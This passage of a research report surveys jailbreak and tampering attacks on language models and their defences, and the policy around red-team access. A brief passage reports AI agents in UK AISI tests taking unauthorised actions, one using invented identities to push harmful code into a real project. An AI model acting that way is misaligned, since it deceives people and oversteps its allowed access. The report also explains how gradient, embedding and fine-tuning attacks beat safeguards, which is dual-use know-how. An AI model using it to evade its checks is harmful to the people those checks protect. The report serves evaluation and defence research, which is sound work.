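| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 5% | 5% | 13% | 62% |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | – | 7% | 3% | 7% | 35% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 5% | 0% | 22% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 15% | 0% | 42% | 57% |

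On Qwen 2.5 7B, GCG succeeded on 51 requests and IHO on 52. GCG also did at least as well as PAIR and Best-of-N on both undefended Qwen models. On Circuit Breakers, GCG succeeded on none and IHO on 37. The other text-only attacks in the table did little better than GCG, so IHO's large lead reflects the strength of IHO more than an advantage of black-box attacks in general.

IHO had trained on these 60 requests, but it also beat GCG on 40 new ones against Circuit Breakers. It succeeded 72% of the time, while GCG, which starts a fresh search for every request, still scored 0%. Unlike GCG, IHO had also trained on StrongREJECT's scores. Only IHO's results were checked with human labels and a second judge, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

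The threshold affects GCG's results too. When any score above 0.5 counted as a success, its success rate against latent adversarial training rose from 10% to 48%, so it often got answers that were only partly harmful. Against Circuit Breakers, the rate rose only to 7%.

The dashes mark the targets where IHO's developers considered GCG inapplicable. The detector, PolyGuard, is a separate model that reads prompts and answers and replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal. Standard GCG's loss covers only the target model, and there is no gradient through the decision to block an answer. A white-box attacker could still adapt GCG, because PolyGuard's weights are public. The attacker could add PolyGuard's score for the prompt to the loss, or choose among GCG's candidates by running them through the whole system.

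### What the equal budget leaves out

The limit of 512 answers doesn't include the work each attack did beforehand. GCG ran its usual 500 steps, or about 256,000 evaluations, for each request. IHO's training used 1,536 answers per request.

A rough estimate suggests that GCG used more computation than IHO. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with eight billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, GCG's evaluations come to about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per request. Writing IHO's training prompts takes about 3 × 10¹⁶. The target's answers, the judge and the training itself add to IHO's total, but probably not enough to bring it up to GCG's. Giving GCG more computation might not, by itself, have made it succeed.

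The way the test counted GCG's answers probably hurt its results more. GCG drew 50 answers at every step, but the test counted only the last 512, which came from roughly the last ten suffixes. Successive suffixes differ by a single token, while IHO's attacker wrote a separate prompt for each answer. GCG might have done better if the test had also counted earlier answers, since RAILS got most of its improvement from saving and checking candidates from earlier in the search.

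An attacker with the weights could also have run IHO. To measure what access is worth, an evaluator has to compare the best attack available to each attacker:

value of access = best success rate with the weights − best success rate without them

On Circuit Breakers, an attacker with the weights and one with only API access can both reach a success rate of at least 62% by running IHO. The attacker with the weights can then try gradient attacks on the 23 requests where IHO failed. Having the weights therefore can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, but the 2026 table doesn't show how much they help, because it gives the results of each attack separately.

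### Better attacks with the same access

GCG can make its target, an agreeable opening phrase, likely and still fail to get a harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* gives an example in which GCG found a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a more than 60% chance of starting with the target phrase, but the model went on to give a harmless answer.

The paper kept GCG's search and replaced the objective. If x is the prompt, y* the agreeable phrase and h(y) a judge's score for answer y, the two objectives are:

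- ordinary GCG: maximise P(y* | x)
- new objective: maximise Σ P(y | x) · h(y), summed over all possible answers y

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the attack estimates the sum from up to four: the agreeable phrase, a random answer, the model's most likely answer and the most likely harmful answer the model has given so far. Each answer's weight is its own score minus the average score of the others, apart from a small constant that keeps the search stable. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights before that constant are 0.8, −0.27, −0.27 and −0.27. The attack then changes the prompt to make the harmful answer more likely and the others less likely.

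The new objective raised success on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%, and on Circuit Breakers from 2% to 23%. For requests where the attack had worked on the undefended model, the researchers also replaced the agreeable phrase with the harmful answer that model had given. This raised success on Circuit Breakers to 50% of those requests, or about 73 of the full set of 200. On Llama 3 8B, the new attack beat ordinary GCG over most running times, even when GCG ran for 5,000 steps.

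The same paper measured how much the gradient contributes. On 50 requests to Llama 3 8B, it compared gradient-guided token swaps with random ones, using either the old or the new objective to choose the best candidate. Random swaps did worst under each objective, but random swaps with the new objective did much better than ordinary GCG, which uses the gradient. The gradient therefore helped, but the new objective helped far more. In the tests by Hofer and colleagues, by contrast, random swaps did better than gradient-guided ones.

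Panfilov and colleagues kept access and the amount of computation fixed and still found much stronger gradient attacks. In their test on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, agents developed methods on one harmful request, and the researchers then ran old and new methods on 40 others. I-GCG, the best of the older methods, reached a loss of 0.02 on the first request but 0.91 on the others. The best agent-written method reached 0.13 on the first and 0.23 on the others. If the researchers had tested only the first request, I-GCG would have looked like the stronger attack, but it succeeded on only 48% of the others.

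Strong black-box and gradient attacks have both broken MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues' black-box search succeeded in 96% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version, with a median of 37 queries per success. The best agent-written gradient attacks reached 100% with a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, enough to process a 100-token prompt about 70,000 times. The search had to make an agent take harmful actions, whereas the gradient attacks only had to make the model print a word. The search also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its prompts, and the query count doesn't include that work.

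### Attacks on embeddings

An attacker with the weights can feed the model altered embeddings instead of searching for a prompt. These embeddings need not match any real token. The gradient then works as it does on images, because the attacker can change each number slightly.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) included an attack of this kind in its tests of the defence, and the attack succeeded on only 9.6% of requests to the Llama 3 version. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious, because an attack with no limit on the size of its changes should almost always succeed. They made three changes:

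1. They replaced ordinary gradient descent, which was very sensitive to its step size, with steps that use only the sign of the gradient.
2. They started from the embeddings of a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical letters.
3. They collected an answer every five steps, up to 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rate to 51.7%, and the third raised it to 100%. Schwinn and Geisler did not tune any settings. They checked 20 answers that the judge had marked as harmful and found that it had misjudged one, on a request where other answers had succeeded.

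The table compares attacks on this version of Circuit Breakers. The requests and judges varied between studies, so small differences mean little.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Answers counted per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 2026 comparison | Text | 512 | 0% |
| GCG, ordinary objective | Text | 1 | 2% |
| GCG, judge-based objective | Text | 1 | 23% |
| IHO | Text | 512 | 62% |
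| Embedding attack, original | Embeddings | 1 | 9.6% |
| Embedding attack, first two changes | Embeddings | 1 | 51.7% |
| Embedding attack, all three changes | Embeddings | 20 | 100% |

A tester who tried only GCG, or only the original embedding attack, would have thought the defence was strong. Both attacks improved greatly without extra access, so their early failures were due to poor methods.

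Altered embeddings may have no equivalent in text, so the 100% result does not mean that a harmful prompt exists for every request. Schwinn and Geisler call this kind of access unrealistic for closed models, but recommend the attack as a check on claims of high robustness. The attack shows that the model can still produce the harmful answers and that the defence only makes them harder to elicit.

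### Attacks on activations and weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how much more an evaluator can learn by changing the model itself. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the prompt, including GCG and PAIR, and six "tampering" attacks on the model's embeddings, activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and for versions made with four of the eight methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

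| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting is the technique behind Circuit Breakers. The best prompt attack recovered two percentage points of the model's lost accuracy, while tampering recovered 40. TAR held up best, but the resulting model's text was often not fluent.

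Access to the model clearly helped attackers because it let them change the model as well as the prompt. Gradients alone don't explain the advantage, since two of the five prompt attacks also used them. Fine-tuning on a few examples was especially effective and could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. Attacks that changed the model also needed less computation than the strongest prompt attacks.

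Evaluators can use these results even if real attackers will never have the weights. Che and colleagues found that models that were easier to attack by fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did. Prompt attacks therefore show the least that an attacker could achieve, and fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. This is only a pattern in their experiments, and an unusually good prompt could recover more than fine-tuning did.

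Some of the fine-tuning attacks trained the model on biology papers, so they may have taught it new facts as well as uncovering old ones. The 16 training steps seem unlikely to have taught most of what the model had lost, but the test scores can't separate the two effects. Altering embeddings or activations during a single answer avoids this problem because the weights stay the same.

Tampering attacks can also give false reassurance if evaluators run them with poor settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for good settings for each combination of attack and model. They tested 21 open models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. The defences largely failed against properly tuned attacks. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on examples that contain jailbreak prompts.

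## Whether API-only testing matches real attackers

Testers who can change a model's weights or activations usually find more failures than testers who can only send it prompts. But most people who attack a commercial chatbot can't change its weights, so attackers may be unable to cause some of the extra failures in practice. The realism of a text-only test depends on how attackers work and what they can get access to.

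### What attackers do in practice

At a research seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, attendees from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared that remark with evidence from companies. Their group included researchers at Meta and the security firm Norton.

Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data from its working detector of phishing sites, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of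 the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that were decades old.

An attack like HopSkipJump ends just across the decision boundary, so its results should appear among the pages that the detector classified with low confidence. This sample would miss any attack that made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence.

A 2021 contest gave clearer evidence of what skilled people do when queries are scarce. Teams had to get phishing pages past detectors they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries. HopSkipJump would reach that number in its third round on a single image. The winners and the third-placed team relied only on their knowledge of phishing. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, one team encoded its phishing pages and mixed the result with Bible verses to make the distribution of characters look more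 natural. This fooled all seven detection models.

The winners were also the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts alone are a poor measure of cost, because using fewer queries can take a lot of human time. They examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted labour.

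Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove attackers never compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could show whether they do. Later papers repeat their finding more often than they add to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade one, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this. It adds that outsiders usually can't query such detectors, so even a label-only attack assumes too much access.

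The case studies also date from before most companies used chatbots. Guessing still seems to work well against language models, since people found attacks in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues set them. But the argument depends on how much effort each kind of attack takes, which changes over time. With little human help, AI agents now write better gradient attacks than the published ones, so a criminal with an open model may soon need much less skill to run one.

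### Filters, tools and the rest of the system

Attackers usually have to get past more than a model. Facebook's spam detector, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases, has four layers. The first layers stop attacks that arrive in bulk, such as those that need many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict depends on several layers and is delayed, so spammers may never learn which of their actions caused it. A researcher who attacks only the last model and gets instant answers has advantages that spammers lack.

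A commercial language model is also part of a larger system, which a test of the weights alone doesn't cover. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Filters check the model's input and output. The model may search documents or the web and use tools that send email or run code.

The system around a model can make the product safer or more dangerous than the model alone. A filter may block an answer the model would have given. A tool may turn a wrong answer into a payment to the wrong person, and any document the model retrieves could contain a prompt injection.

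In July 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a failure of this kind in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes it in general terms. The testers found two conventional security holes, which at first seemed useless because of the product's other defences. They then added an agent-hijacking attack, a kind of prompt injection, and the whole chain worked about half the time.

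An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The attack was a test, but it depended on ordinary software flaws that no search over the model's weights would have revealed, which is why the product has to be tested as well as the model.

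*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access to the system itself should be the minimum for any audit. Auditors can easily query an AI system many times, the method works for any kind of model, and it carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong, because an auditor's account may have different settings from a customer's, and the provider can change the system after the audit.

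### The case for giving auditors more access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access than an attacker has, even when the public can reach the system only through an API. An audit team has a few people and a few weeks, while attackers may number in the thousands and can keep trying for as long as the product exists. With the same access, auditors are therefore less likely to find a failure.

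Much of the argument is about the limits of queries, above all that they can't show a model is free of a given kind of failure. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering in them. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor can train classifiers to detect a user's politics from those activations. If no classifier can tell a conservative user from a liberal one, the model has nothing to base pandering on. Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect, and a classifier may fail only because the auditor trained it poorly.

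Black-box auditors also may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For instance, an auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data knows which social biases to look for first.

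Casper and colleagues' claim that white-box attacks are stronger has held up less well for language models. They cite transferred attacks as some of the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2, but Zou and colleagues' suffixes had rarely worked on Claude 2, and text-only attacks have since matched or beaten GCG on many models. Casper and colleagues already accepted in 2024 that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive. Their point that white-box and black-box attacks find different failures has lasted better. A person or an attacker model writing ordinary prose is very unlikely to produce the unintelligible strings that GCG does.

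Developers' main objection is that deeper access could leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk:

- Auditors could run their own computations on the model through a special API, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.
- They could write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one.
- They could work at the developer's offices, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.
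- They could accept confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors.

An API that gives auditors access to a model's internal values is hard to design, because some of those values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's last layer from log-probabilities and a bias setting, though both looked far less revealing than internal values. But developers already trust their employees with this information, and competitors regularly recruit those employees.

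### The government tests of 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with a similar role. Both companies gave the testers far more than an ordinary account provides. The table draws on OpenAI's description and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

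| Kind of access | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Versions with some safeguards removed | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
| Safeguards | Prototypes that were not public | Prototypes before release |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses and detailed content rules |
| Live signals | The written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | The scores of the classifiers that detect jailbreaks |
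| Enforcement | Account bans and some protections switched off | Not described |

Neither company mentions giving the testers weights or gradients. Both describe gray-box access combined with much of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box information. The classifier scores helped testers in the same way that class scores helped Square Attack, by showing whether a blocked prompt had come closer to getting through than the last one. Testers could also develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each layer of protection in turn.

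UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some covered jailbreaks that worked across many requests, and others covered faults in how OpenAI had configured its products that let harmful content pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI says the end-to-end tests were especially useful for finding the configuration faults, so the testers needed the finished product as well as its separate parts.

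At Anthropic, government testers found that false annotations in a text could get it past an early classifier, and that encoded or fragmented requests could escape detection. One jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just patching that attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into one that worked across many requests.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these attacks would have been much harder for an outsider to find. It adds that by the end of the work, attacks that beat its whole system set off many moderation flags while testers were developing them. An ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing such an attack. This is reassuring if the attacker has one account and develops the attack on OpenAI's own service, but less so if they have many accounts, or train an attacker model against an open model and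 send OpenAI only the finished prompts.

The companies wrote these reports themselves and chose which findings to include. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had non-public tools and safeguard details, and that its evaluations benefited from them. But nobody has reported what the same testers would have found in the same time with ordinary user accounts, so the value of the extra access has not been measured.

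The access is also voluntary. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026. UK AISI had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5, although Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected US organisations. Neither side has said the relationship is over.

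Weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent used invented identities to press for harmful code to be added to a real open-source project, but a person rejected the code. UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the provider's cybersecurity safeguards, and it said the set-up did not reflect commercial use. Removing the safeguards let testers see how the model would behave without them, but it also put people outside the test at risk. Ticong reports that Anthropic then paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

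### Attackers who have the weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run every attack that its developer could. They can also leave out the filters, which are separate programs. Testing through the developer's endpoint may therefore make the model look much safer than it is on a stranger's computer. Casper and colleagues point to studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety training. An evaluator of an open model needs to test fine-tuning as well as prompts.

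Some endpoints run open models. An attacker who works out which model an endpoint uses can run GCG on a private copy without being flagged or banned, then send the company only the finished string. Hofer and colleagues' strings worked far more often on the model used to make them than on any other. The company's system prompt, filters and further training may stop the attack from working, but a company that uses an open model shouldn't assume that outsiders can't use gradients.

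Closed weights can also leak. Casper and colleagues cite the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example, and note that leaked models carry the same risk of harmful fine-tuning as openly released ones. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can't patch leaked copies as it would a hosted model. A developer that has tested its model only through the API doesn't know how much protection would remain after a leak.

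Developers who test their own systems already have the weights, so the only benefit of restricting themselves to text is that it realistically simulates an outsider's attack. They can run text-only attacks on the finished product to estimate the present risk to users, and use gradients or fine-tuning to look for failures that outsiders have not found yet. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a defence is still valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Developers can reasonably keep such a defence if they don't describe the model as robust in general.

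### Suspensions and safe harbours

UK AISI worked with OpenAI's account bans switched off, a privilege most outside testers don't have. IHO's developers originally considered testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports that OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming. They did not attack Anthropic's models "for similar reasons" and tested GLM-5.3-Flash instead, so their results don't cover the best-known American models.

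The risk of a ban is partly realistic, since a criminal who sent the same prompts would face it too. But a criminal can open new accounts under false names, which a researcher who publishes under their own name can't safely do. The researcher may also need the same account for other work.

Automatic enforcement also affects people who aren't attacking a model. In October 2026, OpenAI suspended a security researcher for "cyber abuse" after the researcher used its service to study the software of their own Samsung television. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听*, 2026). An OpenAI employee said such blocks were mostly accidental. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, which draws on reporting by 404 Media, says some researchers who examine their own devices are moving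 to open-weight models they can run locally.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had warned of this problem two years earlier in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The paper's 23 authors include Chao and Robey, two of PAIR's developers. According to the paper, leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and companies had already suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. As a result, some researchers chose milder topics, delayed their work or shared results only with personal contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem was.

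Company programmes for researchers do not fully solve this problem. Longpre and colleagues say that admission can depend on knowing someone at the company, and that a company may favour researchers who share its views. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside testers. The company selects the testers and assigns them to projects, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also invites reports of security flaws and pays for some through a bug bounty.

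In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and to coordinate the timing of publication with the company. The limit on testing suits ordinary software flaws, which one demonstration can prove, but fits poorly with jailbreak research. One successful jailbreak shows only that the attack can work, and measuring its success rate takes hundreds or thousands of attempts.

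Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies commit to two safe harbours for good-faith researchers. A legal one would protect them from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules for disclosing what they found, and a technical one would protect their accounts. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or suspend accounts as usual but give researchers a transparent way to appeal.

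In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Getting a chatbot to produce racist text may not count as security research, as breaking into a server clearly does. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre likewise note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encourages protection for security research but that AI safety research has no equivalent.

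In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard agreement to fill this gap. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. It covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a business that builds on another provider's model can't authorise tests of that model. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but HackerOne's announcement doesn't name the companies that have adopted the agreement. It also includes no explicit promise to keep researchers' accounts open, the protection the IHO team lacked.
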